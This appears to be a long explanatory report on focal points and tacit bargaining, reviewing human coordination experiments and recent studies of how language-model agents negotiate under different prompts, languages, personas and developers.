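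Heads and tails are worth the same to both players, so theorists call this a pure coordination game. Schelling thought the idea extended to games in which the players prefer different agreements, as long as the conflict is small compared with what they gain by agreeing. A clue may then favour one player by accident, but Schelling believed that "a rational player can discipline himself to accept the lesser share". This makes sense in the 75/25 game, where an agent that accepts the smaller share when the clue favours the other gets 25 hours, compared with an expected 18.75 without a clue. He also applied the idea to open negotiations in their last moments, when the parties have no more time to talk.

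Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (1994) tested the idea under controlled conditions. They compared people who simply picked an answer with people who earned money for matching a partner, and measured success by the chance that two people drawn at random had given the same answer. In one task, players assigned circles on a grid to squares on the same grid and won if both made the same assignment. They could use the distance from a circle to each square as a clue. Players also favoured equal numbers of circles per square, although this had no effect on their earnings. Many later experiments have replicated the finding that people can use such clues to coordinate in pure coordination games.

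### Bacharach's theory of frames

Schelling did not say how to work out which clue two players will use. In the 1990s, the economist Michael Bacharach proposed a formal answer called variable frame theory. A player's frame is the set of attributes, such as colour or position, that the player uses to describe the options. Players who cannot tell two options apart must choose between them with equal probability. Each attribute has an availability, the probability that it comes to a player's mind. Among the equilibria that remain, the theory selects the one best for both players.

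Suppose A and B gain something only if they name the same one of ten maintenance slots. Two slots are at night and eight are in the daytime, and one daytime slot falls on a public holiday. Each agent's developer records the time of day, but includes holidays only with probability v. An agent that doesn't know about the holiday picks one of the two night slots at random. If the agents that know about the holiday do the same, each matches half the time. If they all choose the holiday slot instead, each matches with probability v. So an agent should use the holiday only if v is more than one half.

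In this theory, a clue's usefulness therefore depends on both how few options it leaves and how likely the other player is to have it. When v is 0.3, the agents should choose a night slot even if both happen to know about the holiday. Bacharach meant the theory for people, but it fits software agents well, because a developer decides which attributes go into an agent's description of the options.

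### A difference of ten cents

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested what happens to focal points when the players' interests differ slightly. In unpaid pilot experiments in Chicago, two players each chose between the Sears Tower, then world-famous, and the little-known AT&T Building across the street. When meeting at either building was worth 100 to each player, 90 per cent chose the Sears Tower, so two random players would match 82 per cent of the time. When meeting at the Sears Tower was worth 100 to player 1 and 101 to player 2, and meeting at the AT&T Building was worth 101 to player 1 and 100 to player 2, the expected match rate fell to about 52 per cent.

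The paid experiments used the abstract labels X and Y, with different people in each game. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* gives the choices. The last column below is the match rate in the equilibrium without labels, calculated as in the 75/25 game:

| Dollars for players 1 and 2 if both choose X | If both choose Y | Player 1 chose X | Player 2 chose X | Match rate | Match rate without labels |
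|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 76% | 76% | 64% | 50% |
| 5, 5.10 | 5.10, 5 | 78% | 28% | 38% | 50% |
| 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 33% | 61% | 46% | 50% |
| 5, 10 | 10, 5 | 36% | 60% | 47% | 44% |

The label X helped players coordinate only when the payoffs were equal. When the payoffs differed by ten cents, players did worse than they would have by tossing coins, because most of them chose the option that was better for the other player. When the difference was a dollar or more, most chose the option that was better for themselves.

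Crawford and his co-authors explain the reversal with a level-k model. A level-0 player doesn't think about the other player and leans towards the option that pays it more. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on. Suppose a level-0 player chooses its better-paying option with probability 0.53. In the ten-cent game, a level-1 player expects 0.53 × 5 = $2.65 from the option the other player prefers and 0.47 × 5.10 = $2.40 from its own, so it chooses the other player's. In the one-dollar game, its own option is worth 0.47 × 6 = $2.82, so it chooses that. Two level-1 players therefore fail to match in either game, because each chooses the other's preferred option in the first and its own in the second. The model produces this reversal only if the level-0 probability is in the narrow range from about 0.505 to 0.545.

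van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, repeated these games with 142 students in Mannheim and Heidelberg. The students worked in pairs, and each wrote a message to persuade their partner. The match rate was 93 per cent with equal payoffs and 49 or 50 per cent in the three unequal games. The students did not reproduce the tendency to give way in the ten-cent game, since a small majority preferred their own better option at every size of difference.

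When payoffs were equal, 49 of the 56 messages that involved some thought about the other side started from the labels. In each of the unequal games, at most nine of about 92 such messages did. Most instead began by assuming that a naive player would want the higher payoff. One student, playing for an extra four euro cents, argued that a person could give in over so little, that the other side would think so too, and that their own group should therefore take the better option.

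### Discs on a table

Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, found that people can use clues to coordinate despite a conflict of interest. Two players saw a nine-by-nine grid, with one player's base on the left and the other's on the right. Discs worth stated amounts of money lay on other squares. Without communicating, each player marked the discs they claimed. If both players claimed any of the same discs, they both got nothing. Otherwise, each received the value of the discs they had claimed.

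Each participant played 24 games without learning the results along the way. In half of the games, some discs lay closer to one base than to the other, so each player could claim those on their own side. In the other half, the same discs lay in the middle column, equally far from both bases. Ten games allowed a division of £5 each. In ten others, one disc was worth £1 more, so the most equal efficient division was £6 and £5. The remaining four had more unequal divisions, of £8 and £3 or £10 and £1.

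Players tended strongly to claim the discs on their own side, and these games had more efficient outcomes than the corresponding games with discs in the middle. The tendency was much weaker, but still present, when equal division was impossible. Later work by the same group, with a third type of game, suggests that conflicting preferences cause most of this weakening, more than unequal payoffs as such.

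The size of the conflict cannot explain the difference from the X and Y games, because the one-dollar game and the £6 and £5 games have the same payoff ratio. The weakness of X as a label cannot explain it either, because the Sears Tower was a strong label and also lost its effect. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2025), in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, suggest that the difference came from what the players were doing. In the X and Y games, each player chose between two complete lists of payoffs, which made the conflict obvious, whereas at the table players decided which objects to claim. Being near a disc may also have suggested ownership, and the instructions used the words "claim" and "agreement". This explanation is plausible, but the designs differ in all these ways at once, so the experiments do not show which difference matters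 most.

The 2025 paper also tested what kind of reasoning the players used. It kept the same 24 tables but applied the payoff rule to each disc separately, so a disc claimed by both players was lost without affecting the others. Claiming every disc is then never worse than claiming fewer, whatever the other player does. A player who reasons at level 1 or higher should therefore claim everything, and two such players get nothing. A team reasoner instead asks which rule would be best for both players if both followed it, and so claims about half the value, using the discs' positions where they help.

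Among 100 participants, between 35 and 63 per cent claimed every disc, depending on the game, and more than half did so in only four games. Most of the others claimed one side of the most equal division. They also claimed near discs more often than far ones. Some players favoured by the layout did not take their advantage. When the two discs were worth £6 and £5 or £8 and £3, more of the favoured players claimed the smaller disc than unfavoured players claimed the larger one. This resembles the excessive politeness in the ten-cent game.

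Position also helps less when players do not know each other's payoffs. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019), players who knew only their own payoffs still acted on them, although this information could not help them coordinate, and the positional clues had only a small effect. Separately built agents may well know only their own payoffs too.

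### Matching questions for language models

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 language models the questions that Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham in 2010. Each city had 14 questions, each with a short list of options. In the "pick" version, the model chose an option. In the "guess" version, it guessed another model's choice, and in the "coordinate" version, both models were rewarded if they matched. The main analysis covered seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. Each model answered each question 90 times, 30 for each of three random orders of the options.

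The researchers scored answers with the coordination index, the chance that two answers drawn at random agree. If n players choose among m options and m_j of them choose option j, the index is the sum of m_j(m_j − 1) over all options, divided by n(n − 1). Multiplying the index by m makes questions with different numbers of options comparable. With five options, the result is about 1 for random choice and 5 for complete agreement.

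People in Nottingham scored 1.20 when they just picked, 1.98 when they guessed and 2.18 when they tried to coordinate. The models were well ahead of people at picking, but their lead shrank or reversed in the other two versions. With the seven models pooled, they remained competitive with people in Amsterdam, but people clearly did better in Nottingham.

Models can score high at picking without sharing a sense of what stands out. If a five-option question were presented in three lists, each beginning with a different option, a model that always chose the first option would score about 1.6. That is well above the human picking scores, even though the model's choices would not depend on the content of the options.

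Models often chose the first option listed. In one question, the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People who tried to coordinate mostly chose Florida, while the models almost always chose the first option. Some explained that another model would probably do the same, which is good reasoning if both see the options in the same order. But if each sees the five options in an independent random order, two models that always choose the first will match only one time in five, the same rate as choosing at random.

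The GPT-oss models have low, medium and high reasoning settings, but the higher settings did not improve coordination and sometimes reduced it. In its logs, GPT-oss-120B, the larger of the two models, made increasingly elaborate arguments that often ended in an arbitrary choice of the first option. Higher reasoning also led models to rely on obscure clues. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to guess 2000, while many models chose 1979, the only prime number. When asked to think as a person from Nottingham, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978, the year the football club Nottingham Forest won the league.

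### What the prompts changed

The researchers tried three additions to the prompt. One recommended the option most different from the rest. Another defined four properties that make an option stand out and ranked them: being the only option with some property, being extreme, being central, and being the only option without some property. The third told the model that it was from Amsterdam or Nottingham and that its partner was a person from the same city. These are the scores in the "coordinate" version for two families, each with its own models pooled:

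| Prompt | Amsterdam, Llama | Amsterdam, Qwen | Nottingham, Llama | Nottingham, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Most different option | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.29 | 1.69 |
| Four ranked properties | 2.17 | 2.08 | 2.05 | 1.77 |
| Person from the city | 2.59 | 2.80 | 2.66 | 2.31 |
| People, for comparison | 1.85 | 1.85 | 2.18 | 2.18 |

Only the prompt about the city helped consistently. The ranked list lowered three of the four scores, even though it gave every model the same rule. Each model still had to decide which option was "central" or "unique", and a year can be unique because it is prime or because it begins a millennium.

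Two models can agree with each other and still disagree with people, as happened when a prompt recommended choosing the most different option. From the list of places, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only one in Canada. From a list of prizes, they chose "win nothing", while people chose "win money".

Mixing answers from people and GPT-oss-120B therefore lowered the scores in many cases. In the Nottingham "coordinate" version, the mixed group scored 0.87 lower than people alone with no addition to the prompt, 1.04 lower with the prompt that favoured the most different option, and 0.49 lower with the prompt about the city. In Amsterdam, the loss was 0.54 with no addition and close to zero with any of the three additions. Models also coordinated better within their own family than across families, so coordination is harder for two agents from different developers.

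### The Bargaining Table against recorded players

The same study used the Bargaining Table, a variant of the disc game that Isoni and colleagues introduced in 2013. Dor Mizrahi and colleagues (2020) had already recorded how people play this variant. Discs with different values again lie on a board of nine by nine squares, but each player now assigns every disc to one of the two players. If both assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20 per cent of its value, even if each assigned it to the other. With five discs there are 32 possible divisions, and each is an equilibrium if both players choose it.

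Aharon and colleagues described the board to the models in text, with coordinates, and paired their answers with the recorded choices of 93 university students. They compared the result with simple rules and with an "adaptive" program, trained on other students' choices to maximise its own payoff. The table gives total payoffs when the first player is replaced in this way:

| First player, paired with recorded students | First player's total | Student's total | Sum |
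|---|---|---|---|
| Another student | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| Rule: claim every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |
| Adaptive program | 36.1 | 16.0 | 52.1 |
| Rule: each disc to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| Language model | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |

The language model earned more than the student it replaced, and so did its partner. But both did better still under the rule of giving each disc to the nearer player. That rule needs no reasoning about the other player, and two agents using it on the same board would agree on every disc except those equally far from both players.

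The model's size affected the students' payoffs more than its reasoning setting did. With no addition to the prompt, the smaller and larger GPT-oss models both earned about 28.5, but students earned 18.8 when paired with the smaller model and 32.0 with the larger one. The larger model presumably contested fewer of the discs that students expected to get. Between low and high reasoning, the models' average payoff rose from 28.2 to 29.0 and the students' fell from 24.9 to 24.6. Asking a model to anticipate the other player's moves and prefer discs that the other was unlikely to want raised the students' payoffs at every reasoning setting and lowered the models' own.

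Each model was tested against people whose choices were already fixed, so these figures do not show how two different models would divide the discs. The main analysis used open-weight models that are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, although the appendix adds tests of GPT 5.4 and two Gemini models on the matching questions.

### Missing labels and conflicting labels

Two agents with different descriptions can fail to share a label in two ways, one much worse than the other. In the milder case, one agent lacks the label. Suppose A's model of the 75/25 game has a label that singles out 25/75, the division that B prefers. If B's model lacks the label, B asks for the larger share three times in four, as in the game without labels. A then expects 18.75 hours whichever division it names, so it loses nothing by following the label. If B also has the label and both follow it, A gets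 25 hours. A should therefore follow the label if there is any chance that B has it. The same reasoning applies to B when A may lack the label, provided that an agent without the label plays the mixed equilibrium.

Now suppose that B certainly has a label, but it may single out 75/25. If the two labels agree with probability w, A expects w units from following its own label and 3(1 − w) from naming 75/25, so A should follow the label only if w is at least 3/4. An agent that the label favours should follow it if w is at least 1/4. The disfavoured agent therefore has to be fairly sure that the other agent's description matches its own.

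van Elten and Penczynski may have produced an example by accident. In another game from the 2008 experiments, players had to choose the same one of three slices of a pie, all worth the same, and the bottom slice differed from the others in colour and position. In 2008, 94 per cent chose the bottom slice and the match rate was 89 per cent. For technical reasons, the 2019 version added the symbols $, # and § to the slices. Only 55 per cent chose the bottom slice, many of the rest chose the one marked $, and the match rate was 44 per cent. The subjects and the procedure differed too, and only about a dozen students mentioned the meaning of the $ sign in their messages, so the symbols may explain little of the drop.

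List order is an especially unreliable label. If each developer's software sorts divisions by its own agent's share, A's list starts with 75/25 and B's with 25/75, so agents that choose the first option never agree. If each list is randomly ordered, they agree half the time. Choosing the first option works every time only if both lists come from one source, such as the administrator who offers the hours.

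Subtler labels depend on judgement, and models' judgements differ too. As part of a test on searches for missing hikers, Aharon and colleagues showed 65 maps to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Each map marked the place where the hiker had been found, and the models were asked whether that place stood out. GPT-5.5 answered yes for 36 maps and Gemini for 19.

The appendix to their study formalises the problem by giving each player a salience function, which scores each equilibrium by how much it stands out. If the players have the same function and a shared way to break ties, one equilibrium stands out for both. If their functions differ, there may be no such equilibrium, because each player's most salient equilibrium can be the other's least salient. There is still one if both players sort the equilibria into the same groups by equal salience, and either only one equilibrium is alone in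 its group or the players agree on which of the lone equilibria stands out most.

A division can be alone in its group because of its payoffs, even without labels. Suppose A and B can also choose 40/40, which leaves 20 hours idle. If the agents swap places, 75/25 and 25/75 change into each other, while 40/40 stays the same. Both agents can therefore identify 40/40 whatever their developers call the options, and each would get 40 hours instead of the 18.75 it expects from the equilibrium in which they choose at random between the other two. But both agents have to look for a division that is alone in its group. An agent that uses Nash's formula would reject 40/40, because its Nash product is 1,600, and would face a tie between the other two, which each have a product of 1,875.

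## Language models given the same negotiation in different words

Labels are only a small part of what a developer gives a language model that will negotiate. The model also gets a prompt that sets out the rules and payoffs, assigns it a side, and often specifies a language, a character or a story. Agents A and B would get their prompts from different developers, and the wording might change which division each agent aims for even if both prompts describe the same 100 hours and the same fallbacks.

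Some changes of wording change the game itself. If A's prompt adds that the hours lose a tenth of their value with every refused offer, or that A will meet B again next month, bargaining theory predicts a different agreement, so a model may be right to change its offer. Telling A to negotiate in Hindi or to be polite changes only A's style. The fallback, the possible divisions and the payoffs stay the same, so an agent that followed Nash's formula would claim the same share.

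Testing this takes many runs, because a model's behaviour varies even when the prompt does not. Suppose an experimenter runs a negotiation n times with each of two prompts, and A's share has a standard deviation of s hours (roughly, its typical distance from the average). The usual statistical test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between the prompts only if the true difference is at least about

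2.8 × s × √(2/n)

If s is 25, an experiment with 30 runs per prompt can reliably detect a shift as small as 18 hours, and one with 500 runs per prompt can detect a shift as small as 4.4 hours. A small experiment that finds no significant effect is therefore weak evidence that the wording doesn't matter.

### Language

Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Bargaining*, varied the language of a negotiation and kept the rules and payoffs fixed. They used NegotiationArena, a platform that Federico Bianchi and colleagues built in 2024 for language models to play simple bargaining games. The instructions were always in English, but for the Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati games an added line told the agents to speak and bargain only in that language. Each of four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku) played every other model 30 times in each role, for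 each language and each of three games. This gave 360 matches per language in each game, and 4,320 in total.

In the ultimatum game, the players had 100 units to divide:

| Language | Average opening offer | Acceptance rate | Proposer's payoff | Responder's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43.3 | 93% | 62.1 | 36.3 |
| Hindi | 45.1 | 88% | 59.4 | 37.0 |
| Gujarati | 43.2 | 84% | 58.6 | 35.3 |
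| Punjabi | 38.0 | 87% | 63.3 | 33.4 |

Offers in Punjabi were significantly lower than those in the other three languages, and acceptance was significantly lower in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English. Only one of the 12 payoff comparisons between languages was significant, with proposers earning more in Punjabi than in Gujarati.

The other payoff differences may still be real. With 360 games per language and this spread of payoffs, the smallest detectable difference under the formula above is four to five units, and the largest gap between English and another language was 3.5. The payoff figures are also hard to reconcile with the acceptance rates. The English payoffs add up to 98.3 units, which is impossible if 7 per cent of the games gave both players nothing. Either the averages leave out some failed games or the acceptance rate omits some agreements.

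Sinha and colleagues repeated the ultimatum game with two paraphrases of the added line and with a version written in the target language. Offers were lowest in Punjabi with every version. But with one paraphrase, the proposer did better than the responder in 70.8 per cent of the Punjabi games that were not ties, compared with 52 to 57 per cent with the other versions. On this measure, rewording one sentence made a bigger difference than changing the language had.

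Language had little effect on payoffs in the other two games. When the models haggled over a price, the seller's average gain was between 7.1 and 8.2 of the 20 units at stake, and the differences between languages were not significant. When they exchanged resources, they traded about 16 units in English and nearly 19 in the other languages, but ended up with almost the same totals.

All four models are now several generations old, and the prompts told them not to reason step by step. There were enough games to show that language affected these models' offers, but current models may behave differently. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) summarises a similar finding, that models cooperate more when prompted in English than in Arabic or Mandarin. That result comes from cooperation games, in which the players do not bargain.

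### Buyers and sellers

A developer also has to tell an agent which side it is on. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house, using a scenario from an earlier experiment with people. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Both sides knew the asking price was $240,000, but neither knew the other's limit. If both sides value money equally, Nash's formula gives $230,000.

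Each model played both sides of 100 negotiations. These are the median prices, with the seller's share of the $10,000 between the two limits:

| Negotiators | Median price | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% |

The same model played both sides, so the buyers' advantage must have come from the roles and whatever the prompt attached to them. Part of it came from poor play, as sellers using three of the models often revealed their lowest price early, against their instructions.

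In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) found a different tilt in a larger experiment with 9,840 negotiations. A seller that can make a product for 30 a unit negotiates with a buyer that can resell it for 60. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they never agree. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. Liang and Xu used nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and measured the buyer's share of the surplus, the total profit from the agreement.

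When each model negotiated with itself, the buyer's average share was 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's Gemini models and 70 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen models. GPT-4o-mini gave the buyer 40 per cent in this negotiation, although it had typically left the buyer everything when it was selling a house. The two negotiations differ in their rules as well as their stories, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of wording. It does show that developers cannot assume a model that favours the buyer in one setting will do so in another.

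GPT-4o-mini agents also often accepted contracts that would lose them money, although the prompt told them to reject such contracts. This happened to at least one side in 36 per cent of the model's negotiations, compared with 20 per cent for the small Qwen2.5-14B and close to zero for most of the others. An odd division between older, small models may therefore reflect arithmetic errors more than any response to the role. This also weakens the evidence from the house sales.

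### Personas

Developers can also tell an agent to adopt a persona. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) tests this in a game between a buyer and a seller. Sellers with an altruistic persona won 38 of 250 games and drew 20. Sellers with a competitive or cunning persona got high prices, especially from altruistic or cooperative buyers.

The altruistic sellers may not have done anything wrong. An agent told to be altruistic may reasonably value the buyer's gain as well as its own. If so, a low price is better for it than its score indicates. This kind of persona changes the agent's utilities, and therefore changes the game.

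A persona can also prevent agreement. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) found that agents with disagreeable personas largely stopped reaching agreements in a bargaining task. The adjectives in the prompt might have amounted to an instruction to refuse, so the researchers also tried a more neutral paraphrase, which produced a weaker effect in the same direction. Two prompts that describe roughly the same character can therefore differ in how often they lead to a deal.

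Anthropic's *Project Deal* tested negotiating styles with real goods. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees for a week in December 2025, with a budget of $100 per employee. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to trade and how their agents should negotiate, and Anthropic turned each employee's answers into a prompt for their agent.

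Some employees asked for a polite agent and others for an aggressive one. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that aggressive prompts had no significant effect on whether items sold, what sellers earned or what buyers paid. But 186 deals are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Even if half had involved aggressive agents, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The employees also chose the styles, so the aggressive agents may have had different goods to sell.

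Prompts seem to matter more when they contain a strategy. Liang and Xu cite a competition in which Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran 182,812 negotiations between agents whose prompts came from 286 people, and found that the strategy in the prompt was a central influence on the results. Liang and Xu also cite a study in which Alex Imas and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied who wrote the prompt. The differences between the writers carried over into the agreements and became larger.

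### Stated patience

Liang and Xu's prompts also stated how patient each side was. If the parties agree in round τ, a side with profit π gets a utility of

δ^(τ − 1) × π

where δ is its patience, a number between 0 and 1. With δ at 0.9, each round of delay costs a tenth of the remaining value, and with δ at 0.4 it costs 60 per cent. Both agents knew both numbers. Stating a different δ therefore changes the game, and theory predicts a different division. If A and B take turns making offers for the 100 hours, and δ is 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B, the equations for impatient agents in the section on fallbacks give A 94 hours if it makes the first offer and 84 if B does.

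Liang and Xu compared the models with a computed equilibrium in which the seller also draws the right conclusions about demand from the buyer's offers. When the models negotiated with themselves, these were the buyer's average shares:

| Buyer's δ | Seller's δ | Buyer's share in equilibrium | Buyer's share with the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 71% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40% |

The models responded in the right direction but only about 40 per cent as strongly as the equilibrium requires. People in Anbarci and Feltovich's experiments also responded too weakly to their fallbacks.

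Liang and Xu call patience the strongest single influence on the division because it accounts for 90 per cent of the variation that the experiment's factors explain. Those factors (patience, type of buyer, who opens, and how capable the model is) together explain only 15 per cent of all the variation in the buyer's share, so patience explains about 14 per cent of the total. The developer is not one of the factors, so the remaining variation includes differences between developers as well as chance.

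A person brings their own patience to a negotiation, but a developer can write any level of patience (δ) into an agent's prompt, whatever delay really costs. To test whether misstating it raises profits, Liang and Xu set one agent's stated δ to 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4, kept the other's at 0.9, and calculated profits at the true cost of delay. When the true δ was 0.9, all nine models did best on average as sellers if the prompt stated it correctly. But five of the nine did better as buyers if the prompt understated their patience, which is the opposite of what theory suggests. When the true δ was 0.7, seven of the nine did best as sellers with a stated δ of 0.9.

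Payoffs differed significantly between the three settings, but the size of the gains is less certain. Liang and Xu defined the gain as the difference between the best of the three settings and the true one, and used the same data to choose the best setting and to measure its gain. The gain can therefore never be negative, and chance alone would make it positive. Each combination of model, buyer, opening side and δ had only 15 runs. Liang and Xu also did not test the case where both developers choose the stated patience strategically.

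They also did not test agents that have different information about patience. Suppose A's prompt gives A a δ of 0.9 and B a δ of 0.4, while B's prompt swaps the two values. If A opens by asking for 94 hours, leaving six for B, B refuses, because the values in its own prompt imply that it should get 84 hours when A makes the first offer. Each agent then expects the other to give way, because it believes the other loses more from delay.

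### Stories around the payoffs

A prompt can also present the same payoffs as a sale, a crisis or an abstract game. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tests this in the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way but both do badly if neither does. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to a realistic story, the 14 models tested chose the Nash equilibrium 7.7 percentage points more often on average, and made the choices that were best for the players as a group 10.6 points less often. In 490 prisoner's dilemmas without a story, models chose the equilibrium 91 per cent of the time.

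When a game came with a story, the models' reasoning mentioned consequences beyond the payoffs, so the models may have responded to a different game from the one the researchers had in mind. These games do not involve negotiation, but a developer who describes the machine's users to an agent might have a similar effect.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) studies a setting closer to a negotiation, in which models agreed contracts as customers or suppliers and could later break them. The models behaved in much the same way whether the situation was described as hotel cleaning or as hosting AI systems. Most additions to the prompt had no significant effect, but an instruction not to break contracts and a statement that the parties would meet again each sharply reduced breaches. The second addition changes the game, because a party that expects further dealings has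 more to lose by breaking a contract.

The house sales show much larger effects of background detail. Shah and colleagues rewrote the prompts so that either side had a strong or weak alternative to the deal and more or less time pressure. One version of each prompt also described the house and the prices of similar houses nearby, while the other left this out. These are the median prices when the seller's position was strong or weak and the buyer's was neutral:

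| Model | Strong seller, with details | Weak seller, with details | Strong seller, no details | Weak seller, no details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | $232,500 | $232,500 | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $235,000 | $235,000 | $232,500 | $232,500 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 |

A stronger position never got the seller a better median price, and with o4-mini a weak seller did better than a strong one. Ignoring the alternative can be correct, because under the outside-option principle an alternative worth less than the expected deal has no effect. However, the description of the house moved GPT-4.1-mini's price by three quarters of the available range without changing either side's limit.

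These models are again small, and both agents in each negotiation used the same model. The description might also have suggested a reasonable price that both agents could recognise, as a label can in the division games.

### An appeal for one person or for many

One recent test of framing detected no effect on outcomes. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) ran 1,049 games between 15 agents, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4. One agent, the holder, had $100 and instructions to keep as much as it could. The other, the requester, tried to persuade it to donate. The requester appealed for one identifiable person in half of the games and for a group in a humanitarian crisis in the other half.

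The framing changed what requesters wrote. They named an individual in 80 per cent of their messages in the games about one person and 44 per cent in those about a group. Donations differed less, averaging $19.80 of the $100 in the first case and $22.02 in the second. A statistical model that allows for differences between agents estimates the effect of the group framing at 0.022, or about $2.20 more, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.006 to 0.051, or from 60 cents less to $5.10 more.

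The experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.17 standard deviations, about $5.66. A separate test ruled out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations (about $6.50) but not effects of 0.15 (about $5). This is good evidence that this one change does not have a large effect, but the effect could still be a few dollars. Small shifts can matter, because a shift of a few hours in one agent's claim would be enough to make a demand game fail.

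The game is also not a bargaining problem in Nash's sense, so the result may not carry over to bargaining. Without a donation the holder keeps all $100, so no transfer makes both agents better off in money. Holders gave nothing in 47 per cent of games. A change of wording might have more effect where both sides gain from a deal and have to choose between many possible ones. The two prompts also differed slightly in the tactics they allowed, and a broader set of appeals might have produced a different result.

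In these games, the wording affected donations much less than which model was the holder. The holder's identity explained 47 per cent of the variation in donations, the requester's 2 per cent and the framing about 0.1 per cent. Excluding the agents that gave almost nothing and two that the researchers had trained to be persuasive, the holder's identity explained 22 per cent and the requester's 4 per cent. With the same instructions, the average donation ranged from nothing to $83.50.

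Training accounts for at least some of this difference. Sadab and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on 8,000 conversations in which the assistant always did the persuading and almost never refused a request. With the same prompt, the model gave away 12 per cent of its money as a holder before this training and 84 per cent afterwards.

### Taking the conversation away

Wording would matter least if the agents exchanged only numbers. Shah and colleagues tried this with the house sales, and none of the median prices changed by more than $500. Liang and Xu reran their main experiment this way in 2,160 negotiations. The rate of agreement fell from 98.9 to 96.4 per cent, and each developer's models still reached their characteristic divisions.

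The effect of removing conversation on the division depended on the model. GPT-5-mini's average share as a buyer rose from 42 to 51 per cent. The division also shifted towards the buyer for GPT-4o-mini, but towards the seller for the two stronger Gemini models. The other five models showed no detectable shift. Conversation explains part of the division for some models, but most of the differences between developers appear in the numbers the models propose.

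Liang and Xu also removed δ from the prompt and from the payoffs. Negotiations lengthened from an average of 3.4 rounds to 4.0, but the order of the developers stayed the same. Because delay no longer reduces the payoffs in this version, their benchmark theory does not predict a unique division.

### The same prompt for models from different developers

A base language model learns to predict text, and further training, often called alignment, then adjusts it towards answers that people approve of. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared how well 120 pairs of base and aligned models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, negotiation and other repeated games. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons.

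When the researchers added instructions to act as a naive, expert, fair, selfish or emotional person, base models still predicted better than aligned models in at least 94 per cent of the comparisons in the bargaining and negotiation games. But in games that people played only once, aligned models predicted better by about four to one.

This experiment measured predictions of human choices, so it does not show how alignment changes a model's own bargaining, but it is relevant to agents that must predict how a person will respond. An aligned model may be good at predicting what someone will do when the parties each make one simultaneous claim, but bad at predicting how they will react after several refused offers.

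Liang and Xu's experiment gives mixed evidence on whether alignment pushes all models towards the same idea of a fair division, which would help agents from different developers to agree. All nine models gave more equal divisions than the equilibrium when one side was much less patient. Liang and Xu point out that a common effect of training should also have tilted the models in a similar direction, but Qwen models strongly favoured the buyer and OpenAI's slightly favoured the seller.

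Evidence from real transactions between different developers' models is harder to find. Project Deal used only Claude agents. The Decoder reports that stronger Claude models got better prices, and that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. Rankings of models from different developers also need caution. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) cites an attempt to reproduce a well-known negotiation benchmark, which found that the benchmark's ranking was less objective than it had seemed.

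Liang and Xu provide a laboratory test of this case. They paired the three developers' strongest models in their study, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max, in both roles, with 240 negotiations for each arrangement. Newer models have since appeared, but these were far more capable than the ones in the house sales. The table gives the buyer's average share:

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
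|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66% | 79% | 91% |

All 1,440 negotiations between different developers' models ended in agreement, though the choice of models affected who gained more. The models could see each other's offers and had up to ten rounds to adjust.

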